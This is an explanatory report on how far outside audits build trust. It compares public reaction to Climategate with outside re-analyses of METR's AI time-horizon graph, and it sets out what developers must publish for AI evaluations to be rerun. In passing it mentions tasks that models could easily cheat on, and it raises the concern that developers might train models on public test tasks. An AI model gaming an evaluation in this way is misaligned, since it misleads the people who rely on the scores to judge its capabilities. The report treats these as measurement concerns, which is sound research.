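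Public attention to Climategate was brief. *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (Kelly, 2014) describes a study of Google searches from 2004 to 2013 by William Anderegg of Princeton and Gregory Goldsmith of Oxford. Searches for "climategate" halved every six days and fell to 10% of their peak after 22 days. Interest in the golfer Tiger Woods's affair, which broke at about the same time, faded at the same rate from a much higher peak. Searches for "global warming hoax" were more common in the year before the e-mails than in the year after.

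Anderegg said this showed that the belief that public trust was permanently damaged was "just not true". Search counts aren't enough to support that conclusion, because someone who types "climategate" may want evidence of fraud or a rebuttal of it, and someone who has made up their mind may stop searching. Goldsmith himself urged caution about reading motives into the data when Hope asked him about it for *What Google searches can (and can't) reveal about climate skepticism* (2014). A small audience also stayed interested. DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) describes research showing that sceptical blogs' fascination with the affair kept growing after the public had lost interest.

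The share of Americans who think warming is happening eventually recovered to near its 2008 level of 71%. It was 68% in spring 2026, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2026), part of the survey series that Leiserowitz and colleagues began.

A national average can stay level while Democrats and Republicans move apart. Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026) reports that the average share of Democrats who worry a great deal about climate change rose from 49% in 2009–2016 to 69% since 2017. Among Republicans, the average fell from 15% to 11%, and this year the share was 6%. These figures measure worry rather than trust, and many things besides the e-mails happened in those years. But they show why a national figure is a poor measure of whether scientists have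 kept the trust of the people most inclined to doubt them.

### Specialists, other scientists and weather presenters

Researchers who work on past climates had less need to decide whether to trust the field as a whole, because they could judge each claim separately. The National Research Council's panel, for instance, had more confidence in the last 400 years of the temperature record than in earlier centuries. A poll question about trust in "scientists" can't measure such distinctions.

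Scientists in other fields knew what good practice looked like but mostly could not check the climate work themselves. According to Raman and Pearce, CRU's critics included scientists from other disciplines, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet* and the British government's chief scientific adviser. In late 2010 an editorial in *Nature* said that "huge damage" had been done to the reputation of climate science. These opinions come from prominent people and don't show how the average chemist or doctor reacted.

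The public polls are not good evidence of how scientists reacted to the e-mails. Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that climategate has had limited impact* cites a survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in which 55% called themselves liberal and 9% conservative, compared with 20% and 37% of the public. If politics largely determined how people took the e-mails, scientists as a group should have reacted differently from the public. The same article argues that people deeply involved in an issue tend to overestimate how much bad news sways everyone else, which may be why scientists feared worse damage than the polls found.

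The closest thing to a survey of outside experts is a survey of television weather presenters. For *"Climategate" Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*, Maibach, Witte and Wilson (2011) e-mailed the members of two professional associations in January and February 2010 and got 571 replies, a response rate of at least 42%. Awareness of Climategate was 82%, far higher than among the public. Of those who had followed the story, 42% said it had made them more certain that global warming is *not* happening, and 2% said it had made them more certain that it is. Conservatives gave the first answer more often (57%) than liberals (15%).

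Weather presenters with the strictest certification in broadcast meteorology reacted to the story much like those with none, after Maibach and colleagues controlled for politics, age, sex and existing beliefs about warming. Presenters who had followed the story trusted climate scientists less than those who had not, scoring 2.8 against 3.2 on a four-point scale. Maibach and colleagues point out that following the story may not have lowered trust, because presenters who already distrusted climate scientists may have been more likely to follow it. They also ran the survey within ten weeks of the story breaking, when its effect was probably near its peak.

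### Does openness earn trust?

Polls give little support to the common claim that scientists will earn the public's trust by publishing their data and admitting their mistakes. In Leiserowitz and colleagues' series of polls, trust rose from 74% to 76% between January 2010 and May 2011, a period that includes all three British inquiries, but a change that small could be chance. Most people had not heard about the e-mails, and probably few of them heard that a university later released a file of station data.

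The polls don't refute it either, because everyone lived through the same events, leaving no comparison group that saw scientists behave more openly. An experiment can create one by showing some people, chosen at random, that a study's data are public, that its author corrected an error, or that another team got the same result. The effects may well be small. An experimenter needs roughly 1,600 people in each group (16/0.1²) for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is more than the total sample of most of these polls.

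*Questionnaire* is the survey form for an American experiment that tests 20 kinds of information meant to strengthen trust in climate scientists. Participants say how much they trust climate scientists and rate, from 0 to 100, how accurate it is that human activities are causing climate change. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the e-mail surveys, which relied on people to guess what had changed their own minds.

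A survey answer may not predict what someone does. In Stanford's June 2010 poll, 71% had at least moderate trust in environmental scientists and 76% wanted the government to limit businesses' greenhouse gases, but 78% opposed higher taxes on electricity to reduce its use. People's reports of what they paid attention to are no more reliable. Of those who remembered hearing about the e-mails, 71% could not recall any details.

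The case for openness is much stronger for people who can use what scientists release. Published code let Wahl and Ammann's readers see which change moved the hockey stick and by how much, and Berkeley Earth's tests changed Richard Muller's mind, though not Anthony Watts's. The public benefits mostly indirectly, because most people will never run the code and depend on someone they already trust to run it and tell them the result. In the United States, that person's politics matters a great deal.

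AI testing has nothing comparable to Stanford's trust series, partly because the tests are too new for anyone to have asked the same question about them for fourteen years. A general poll on trust in AI would not be a substitute, since a person can distrust the technology and still believe a test that shows it is dangerous. Researchers would need to ask the same people, before and after a particular audit, how far they believe a developer's reported results. They would need to poll evaluators, other scientists and the public separately, and also record what people do, such as whether a hospital that reads a critical audit still buys the system. Without such data, the claim that outside audits will make the public trust AI companies' safety results is a guess, and the climate polls are a reason to expect a small effect.

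## What have outsiders found in METR's time-horizon graph?

METR's graph shows exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and outsiders who re-analysed its data have mostly found the same growth. They trust the estimates for individual models much less. Reasonable changes to the analysis can move a recent model's estimate by a third or more, and errors in the human task times could move it further. One possible error would also change the growth rate, and as of late November 2026 outsiders still lacked the data to test for it.

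### How METR builds the graph

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. In the version that outsiders have studied most, the shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest take up to 30 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, with broadly the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

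Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR records which attempts succeed. For each model it fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that gives the chance p of success on a task that takes people time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6.

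Finally, METR plots each model's h against its release date, with a vertical axis on which every doubling of h takes up the same height. A straight line on this plot means horizons double at a steady rate, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean even odds on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

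### From an hour to a working week

The first version of the graph, in March 2025, used 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR released a revised version with 228. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly to deal with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that models could easily cheat on.

The revision lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Because older models scored lower and newer ones higher, replacing or adding about a third of the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, from 165 days to 131. That is a larger effect than most of the statistical changes outsiders have tried. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

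METR also switched to a different harness. On the original tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. METR found little systematic difference overall, but changes this large are a reason not to rank models by small gaps in their horizons.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR in November, has much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the update's main results, citing the news site The Information.

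| Version | Tasks | Longest 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 59 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 7 months, since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 228 | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.3 months, since 2023 |
| November 2026 | Longer tasks added | About a working week (models including GPT-6 Astra) | 3.6 months |

Faisal writes that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. METR's figure in March 2025 was seven months, though four is close to the later rate.

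### Fourteen tasks

In December 2025, a user called shash42 posted *How to game the METR plot* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. The best models' horizons had grown from about one hour to more than four during 2025, and shash42 counted only 14 tasks in that range in METR's data. METR had published the tasks' topics, mostly cybersecurity contests and machine learning, so a company could train for them, even unintentionally. Getting one or two more of these tasks right would noticeably raise a model's horizon.

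A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model had failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve.

shash42 also suspected that the exponential trend came from the method. Using only each model's overall success rate, without knowing which tasks it solved, shash42 could recover much the same trend. A rough calculation shows why. METR's tasks cover the range from one second to 30 hours fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that range contains log₂(108,000), or about 16.7, doublings. Each doubling of the horizon therefore adds about 1/16.7, or 6 percentage points, to the share of tasks a model solves. A commenter on the post gave overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. By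 this calculation, Opus 4.5 should have 1.8 times GPT-5's horizon and 2.8 times o3's. METR's ratios at the time were 2.1 and 3.1.

The same results can therefore look like a modest rise in a test score or a tripling of ability within a year. But the method doesn't guarantee an exponential trend, because scores might not have kept rising at a steady rate and longer tasks might not have been harder for models. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that replacing the logistic curve with a cruder one still gave exponential growth. Another commenter had estimated horizons using only nearby tasks and no assumed curve, and got a similar trend with wider error bars.

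The shortage of tasks was a fair criticism, and METR's staff agreed with it. The January revision increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times, which is still wide.

### Are the tasks like real work?

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph* (January 2026) objects more broadly, to both the realism of the tasks and the human times. METR had found similar trends on tests in other fields, which seems to defend the graph against these objections. In what appears to be his own comment on the article at Transformer, an AI news site, Witkin answers that those tests share the graph's faults. He says that annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them.

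His point about shared faults is good, as it was for the temperature reconstructions. A constant error could not produce a trend, but training could make the error grow. If companies put more effort each year into tasks that a program can score, test results will improve faster than performance on other work.

METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. In a January 2026 post for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the graph's main creators, complained that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. He said the tasks are self-contained and need no prior knowledge of a codebase, unlike most professional work. Kwa also reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually, and that OpenAI had found no link between the price of freelance software jobs and its model's success rate on them, a result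 he couldn't explain.

In response to criticism of the human times, METR says its contractors are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but new to each task. An engineer who already knows the code would be faster, so a 2-hour horizon on the graph corresponds to less than 2 hours of that engineer's work. Kwa defends the graph by arguing that horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude, so the growth rate can be roughly right even if the level is not.

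*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the graph with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's, and the gap was growing. The METR figures in this comparison were estimated by converting from a different index of AI capability, so the exact ratios deserve little trust. But a growing gap would follow from Witkin's argument, and it would matter to anyone who uses the graph to forecast when AI will do most research.

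The November update partly answers the realism objection. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but thought much more work was needed.

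*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, another forum post, argues instead that the graph understates progress. It objects to requiring the same success rate at every task length and favors measuring models relative to people. The author admits that the resulting horizons are quite sensitive to the human data, and the size of the figure in the title, equal to more than 800,000 years, also suggests this.

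### The regularisation mistake

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. Its code used regularisation, a common technique that penalises extreme values to keep a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The penalty applied to large values of the slope, β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Later that month Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, published an explanation and a long list of other checks. Neither Barry nor METR, in its log of updates, names the person who found the mistake, so the discovery can't be credited to an outside audit.

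The effect depended on how capable the model was. A strong model succeeds on most of the suite's tasks, so METR has to extend its curve past most of the data to find where success drops to 50%. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. Its curve reaches 50% at 4^(1/0.7), or 7.2 hours, if β = 0.7, and at 10.1 hours if β = 0.6. For a weak model that succeeds on only 20% of one-hour tasks, lowering β from 0.7 to 0.6 shortens the horizon from about 8 minutes to 6.

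The mistake therefore made old models look worse and new ones look better, which exaggerated the growth. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with smaller effects on earlier ones. The effect on the trend can be illustrated with a rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is about 7.5 doublings. If the mistake had made the second figure 25% too high, at 15 hours, the rise would have been about 7.8 doublings, and the average doubling time would have been about 4% shorter.

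Barry then tried other reasonable analysis choices. The horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to them because it was closest to the limit of the task suite.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Different success curves | Down by up to about 35% |
| Private tasks only | Down 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | Down about 10–15% |
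| Correction for noise in task lengths | Down about 25–40%, very uncertain |

All of these results are inside the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives for Opus 4.6, but they are all below the 12-hour estimate. Combining the private tasks with the noise correction gives 5 hours 20 minutes, at the very bottom of the interval. The 12-hour estimate was probably too high, unless another error offset these.

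The drop on private tasks could have been a sign of cheating, since a company can train its model on public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not done so, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks behind the drop. Most of those tasks came from a set of five public machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Barry thinks the model is simply good at that kind of work. If so, the 40% drop shows how much a leading model's time horizon can depend on a few tasks.

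In another test, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the original data, the model sometimes failed trivial tasks. A steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so the fitted curve was shallow and crossed 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter length. A measure that falls when a model does better has a problem, and METR deserves credit for publishing the example.

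### How fast, and in what shape?

Jonas Moss asked in February 2026 whether the data show steady exponential growth or something faster. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, he used item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. He treated the models as test-takers and METR's tasks as questions. He then fitted four growth curves, including a straight line on the logarithmic scale, one that bends upward and one that levels off, and found that all four matched the past data about equally well.

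The straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years in mid-2032 on average, while the upward-bending quadratic curve reaches it at the end of 2029. Kwa suspected that METR's older results, back to 2019, would favour the straight line or a slight bend. Moss added them and still couldn't tell which curve fit better. Kwa had pointed out that one influential forecast of when AI will automate coding ranges from 2028 to 2050, depending on how much faster than exponential the growth is.

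The time horizon has grown faster since the first graph. In January 2026 Kwa still stood by the forecast from the original trend, which predicted a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the best horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours after log₂(167/40), or about 2.1, doublings. That would take seven and a half months, until mid-2027. The speed-up could be continuing acceleration or a single change of pace, and Moss's result is a reason not to assume either.

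Moss's other main claim did not hold up as well. He thought METR overstated 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten because it ignored how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curves already account for this variation, since each is fitted to all tasks at once, and Moss agreed that he had misdescribed METR's method. Barry had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that Moss had mixed guessed task lengths with measured ones, which made the tasks look more varied than they are. Two careful statisticians therefore got estimates on opposite sides of METR's, so the 80% horizon is too uncertain to use for planning.

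In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models on all 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, called a spline, which the data can bend:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

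Here α is the model's ability, and f converts the time a task takes humans into difficulty. All the models share the same f and β. The fitted f rises in nearly a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, so a half-hour task was barely harder for models than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

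The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested their method on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. It predicted success better than the usual approach on all 12 measures, though most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the level of GPT-4. Their method moved some of those horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, and Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth.

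They also found that repeated attempts add less information than they seem to. A model's attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Running a model more often on the same 14 tasks would therefore not have solved the problem shash42 raised.

Kwa wrote in January that a spline would be better, but that METR wanted a simple method and had too few tasks to fit many more parameters. Barry tried a separate spline for each model, which didn't beat the simpler curves. Nguyen and Fithian got an improvement by using one spline for all the models. They warn that the relation between time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those METR had at the time, and the November update moves into that range.

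### If the human times are wrong

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) tested how errors in METR's human completion times affect its results. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when it comes from one or two people or from a guess. ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through to the final results, using code written almost entirely by AI, which widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, because someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task can take more than five hours. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

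Kwa had already defended leaving out failed attempts, arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. This is reasonable for some failures, but leaving out all of them makes the tasks look shorter than they are. Correcting for this goes in the opposite direction to Barry's correction, so Barry's results can't simply be treated as the better estimate.

Some algebra explains why the doubling time is so much sturdier than the horizons. A steady trend has the form

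log₂ h = a + D/d

where D is the release date in months, d is the doubling time and a is a constant. Suppose every task really takes k times as long as METR recorded. The success curve depends only on the ratio t/h, so the same curve fits if every horizon is also k times as long. The trend becomes

log₂(kh) = (a + log₂ k) + D/d

Multiplying every horizon by a constant k moves the line up or down but doesn't change the doubling time, d. With k = 2.3, a 40-hour horizon becomes 92 hours, and with k = 1/2.3 it becomes about 17 hours. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the estimated date when models reach a given horizon by log₂(2.3) × 3.6, or a little over four months.

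An error that grows with task length is different. Suppose the true time in minutes is the recorded time to the power 1.1. A one-minute task still takes one minute, a one-hour task takes 90 minutes, and a 40-hour task takes 87 hours. Every log₂ h is then 1.1 times as large:

1.1 log₂ h = 1.1a + D/(d/1.1)

The doubling time is now d/1.1, so 3.6 months becomes 3.3. With a power of 0.9, it would become 4.0 months.

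Errors in the human times could make true growth either faster or slower than the graph shows. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short for a typical professional, and true growth is faster. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias. Barry argues that the longest times in a noisy set are probably overestimates, just as the top score in an exam usually includes some luck, which would make true growth slower. Kwa thought such errors would not change the long-run doubling time much because the tasks cover such a wide range of lengths. He also passed on his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that most long tasks had no human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

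Testing for the bias requires every person's time on every task, including failed attempts, with a code that links one person's attempts without giving a name. An analyst could then fit

log(time) = task length + person's slowness + noise

much as Berkeley Earth separated the temperature from each station's offset. If the people who attempted the long tasks also turned out to be faster than others on the tasks they shared, METR could adjust the recorded lengths.

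The public files have one combined time for each task and a label showing whether METR measured or estimated it. Moss didn't have the individual times in February, and ErnestScribbler was still asking METR for the data to test for the bias in November. Releasing the individual times would help with tasks of up to a few hours but would do little for the longest ones, because METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing three people on each of the other 26 would take at least 624 hours of skilled work, and more if some people failed.

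### Compared with the hockey stick

METR was much more open than the hockey stick's makers. Mann released his code seven years after his paper, while outsiders were rerunning the analysis behind METR's first graph, using METR's code and data, within months of its publication. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 41,629 model runs in the public data for the first version and 24,008 for the revised one. When commenters asked for newer results in December 2025, METR released them within about six weeks.

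Corrections also came faster than they did for the hockey stick. METR fixed the regularisation mistake about a year after the first graph, dated the correction on its website, and published the size of the effect the same month. The hockey stick's correction took six years, and others had to work out the size of the effect. A year was still a long time for an error to remain in code that people could read, and publishing code does not ensure that anyone checks it.

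The arguments over METR's graph were friendlier than those over climate reconstructions. METR's staff answered critics in the comments under their posts, and Moss withdrew a claim there. The climate dispute went through journals, lawyers and two congressional committees. Most of METR's statistical critics liked the project and wanted to improve it, so METR hasn't yet had to respond to an auditor as hostile as McIntyre.

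Both graphs have the least data behind the claims people care about most. The hockey stick graph's claim about the warmest decade in a thousand years depended on 12 indicators and a group of disputed pines. The claim about what the best AI models can do now depends on the longest tasks, most of which nobody has timed. The clear errors in both graphs were small, and the audits contributed more by showing how little evidence supported these claims.

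Some of METR's evidence is harder for outsiders to obtain than tree rings. METR keeps about 85% of the 228 tasks private so that companies can't train on them. An outsider can refit the curves but can't check whether a private task is fair. Companies also retire models, which is partly why METR re-estimated only 14 of its original 33 models for the January revision. By contrast, anyone who doubts the data from the Sheep Mountain pines can go back and take new samples. The graph is still far easier to audit than METR's work inside AI companies. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

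Nearly all the outside work on the graph re-analyzes METR's own runs. Even METR's two releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Agreement among Moss, ErnestScribbler, and Nguyen and Fithian therefore supports the statistics much more than the tasks, as with the seven PAGES 2k methods. An independent rebuild would need new tasks, timed on new people. The closest is a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, who collected thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on a broad range of jobs. Nguyen and Fithian report that, in that study, human time was a poor predictor of whether the AI succeeded.

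## What must be published for an outsider to rerun an AI evaluation?

To rerun an AI evaluation, an outsider needs the exact version of the model, the full harness, the tasks and the scoring code. To compare two models fairly, they also need each model's result on each task. Most published claims about AI systems come with much less material than METR released for its time-horizon graph.

### How much can outsiders check now?

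*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined 61 claims about the performance, safety and reliability of AI models, taken from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It assessed whether a reader could verify each claim using only what the developer had released with it. On a six-field reproducibility rubric, 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The others failed mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or outsiders could not access the setting in which the developer ran the test.

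To check a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, for example, an outsider needs the prompts, the model version and the rules for deciding what counts as a refusal.

Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the 21% is a rough figure. With 61 claims, the margin of error from chance alone is about 10 points either way, and another rubric could give a different share. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from test reports and model cards (short documents that describe a model) and found that 38.1% of all the claims and 26.3% of the safety claims were well supported. Neither audit shows that the remaining claims are false, and published social science is often hard to check too.

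*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that many commitments in 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks were also too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The paper scored the policies on demanding criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%.

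Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked about 100,000 published results for missing settings. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. The missing setting was usually the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the answer is. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developer's entries included 0.0% of these basic settings on average and the outsider's included 16.6%. The paper's database draws partly on leaderboards, so it may miss settings that a developer gave elsewhere, as will anyone who starts from a leaderboard.

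Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. Some of those gaps could be due to chance, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

Developers' scores on at least one test with a simple format match those from independent runs, according to *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations. The test, GPQA-Diamond, is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

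### Should a conference require more?

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should stop taking safety claims on trust. The proposed rule would cover any paper claiming that a highly capable model is safe enough to release, below a danger threshold or adequately safeguarded. Authors would have to list each such claim and state which version of the model they tested, the test environment, which other components were running, and how uncertain the result is.

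Authors would normally publish everything needed to rerun an evaluation. If publication would create a real risk, they could show the evidence to a confidential panel instead. If that is also impossible, a claim based on the evidence could stay in the paper as context but could not support a conclusion that the model is safe to release.

Some evaluations, such as tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, may be too dangerous to publish. The confidential panel is meant for these, though it could leak information or come under the influence of the companies it reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, and would start with at most five papers per conference.

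Companies could also publish their claims elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's unwillingness to show the evidence even in confidence. This reply works for research papers, but companies make many of their safety claims in system cards, which no conference reviews.

Rerunning a test also can't show how a model behaves with real users, who will do things the test didn't cover. The requirement to state test conditions helps a little, because it makes it harder to present a laboratory result as a finding about real use.

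In its first year, the proposal would require only five extra questions on a form that authors already fill in. Adding them seems worthwhile whatever happens to the panel. Two of the main faults Chaudhury found were ambiguous wording and incomplete descriptions, which authors can often fix without revealing secrets.

### How each part of a test moves the score

A score belongs to a model in a particular harness, and an outsider who wants to reproduce it has to match all of these:

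| Part of the test | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning setting, and the company hosting it |
| Prompts | Full text, with the temperature |
| Tools | Harness code and the tools available |
| Limits | Tokens, time and cost allowed per task |
| Attempts | Number per task, and the rule for combining them |
| Environment | Software, memory, processors and network access |
| Tasks | Version number and a list of changes |
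| Scoring | Scoring code, or the grading model and its instructions |

A product name doesn't identify a model precisely enough to rerun an evaluation. Epoch AI tested several open models, whose weights anyone can download and host, and each scored differently depending on the host. Some hosts cut answers short. One ignored the setting for how hard the model should reason, so all three levels performed the same. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on tau-bench, in which a model deals with a simulated customer, differed by 23 points between two interfaces for sending it requests.

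The wording of prompts matters less than it used to. Four popular versions of GPQA-Diamond use four different prompts, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss, scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has so few questions that chance could explain this spread.

Tools matter a lot more. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, switching the tools and the program that runs the agent changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The gap was larger on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of them when prompted to use Python, while Epoch AI got 11% with its own harness, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

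A higher score on an AI evaluation can partly reflect speed rather than skill. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Terminal-Bench 2.0, which gives agents 89 tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in a baseline harness called Terminus-2, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. With 32 times the standard time limit, most of the gap for GPT-5.4 disappeared, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points.

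A test's limits matter most when the claim is that a model *can't* do something. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyberattack test by the UK AI Security Institute. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the danger.

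OpenAI sensibly recommends that reports state the harness, the budget and whether the score is only a lower bound. It also suggests Codex as a possible common harness for comparing different companies' models. That could favour OpenAI, because its own models do much better in Codex at the standard time limit.

The number of attempts can greatly change a score. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five tries, so best-of-five and single-try scores measure different things. Single-try scores are also noisy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where one might expect the model to give the same output each time.

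An AI's score also depends on the computer used for the evaluation. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Entrants to the benchmark's official leaderboard must therefore make five attempts at each task and may not change the limits on time, processors, memory or storage, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026).

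Changes to the tasks and scoring code can affect scores just as much. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released it as version 2.1, some agents' scores moved by as much as 12 points. Success rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mainly because the old scoring code had rejected valid solutions. A reader who sees only "Terminal-Bench" next to a score can't tell which version produced it.

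### Open harnesses and retired models

Sharing a harness is easier than describing one. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, lets an evaluator write the task, tools and scoring as code that others can run. Epoch AI uses Inspect and has published its task definitions for five benchmarks. These definitions are "extremely close" to the code behind its scores, and Epoch plans to link each run to the exact code revision.

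Small differences in code can change a model's score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on a benchmark in one harness and 48.8 in another. The paper introduces a shared format for results, with programs that convert records from Inspect and two other common harnesses. The collection so far includes results from 31 harnesses and formats. On average, these sources include the sampling temperature for only 23% of results and the platform that ran the model for 27%.

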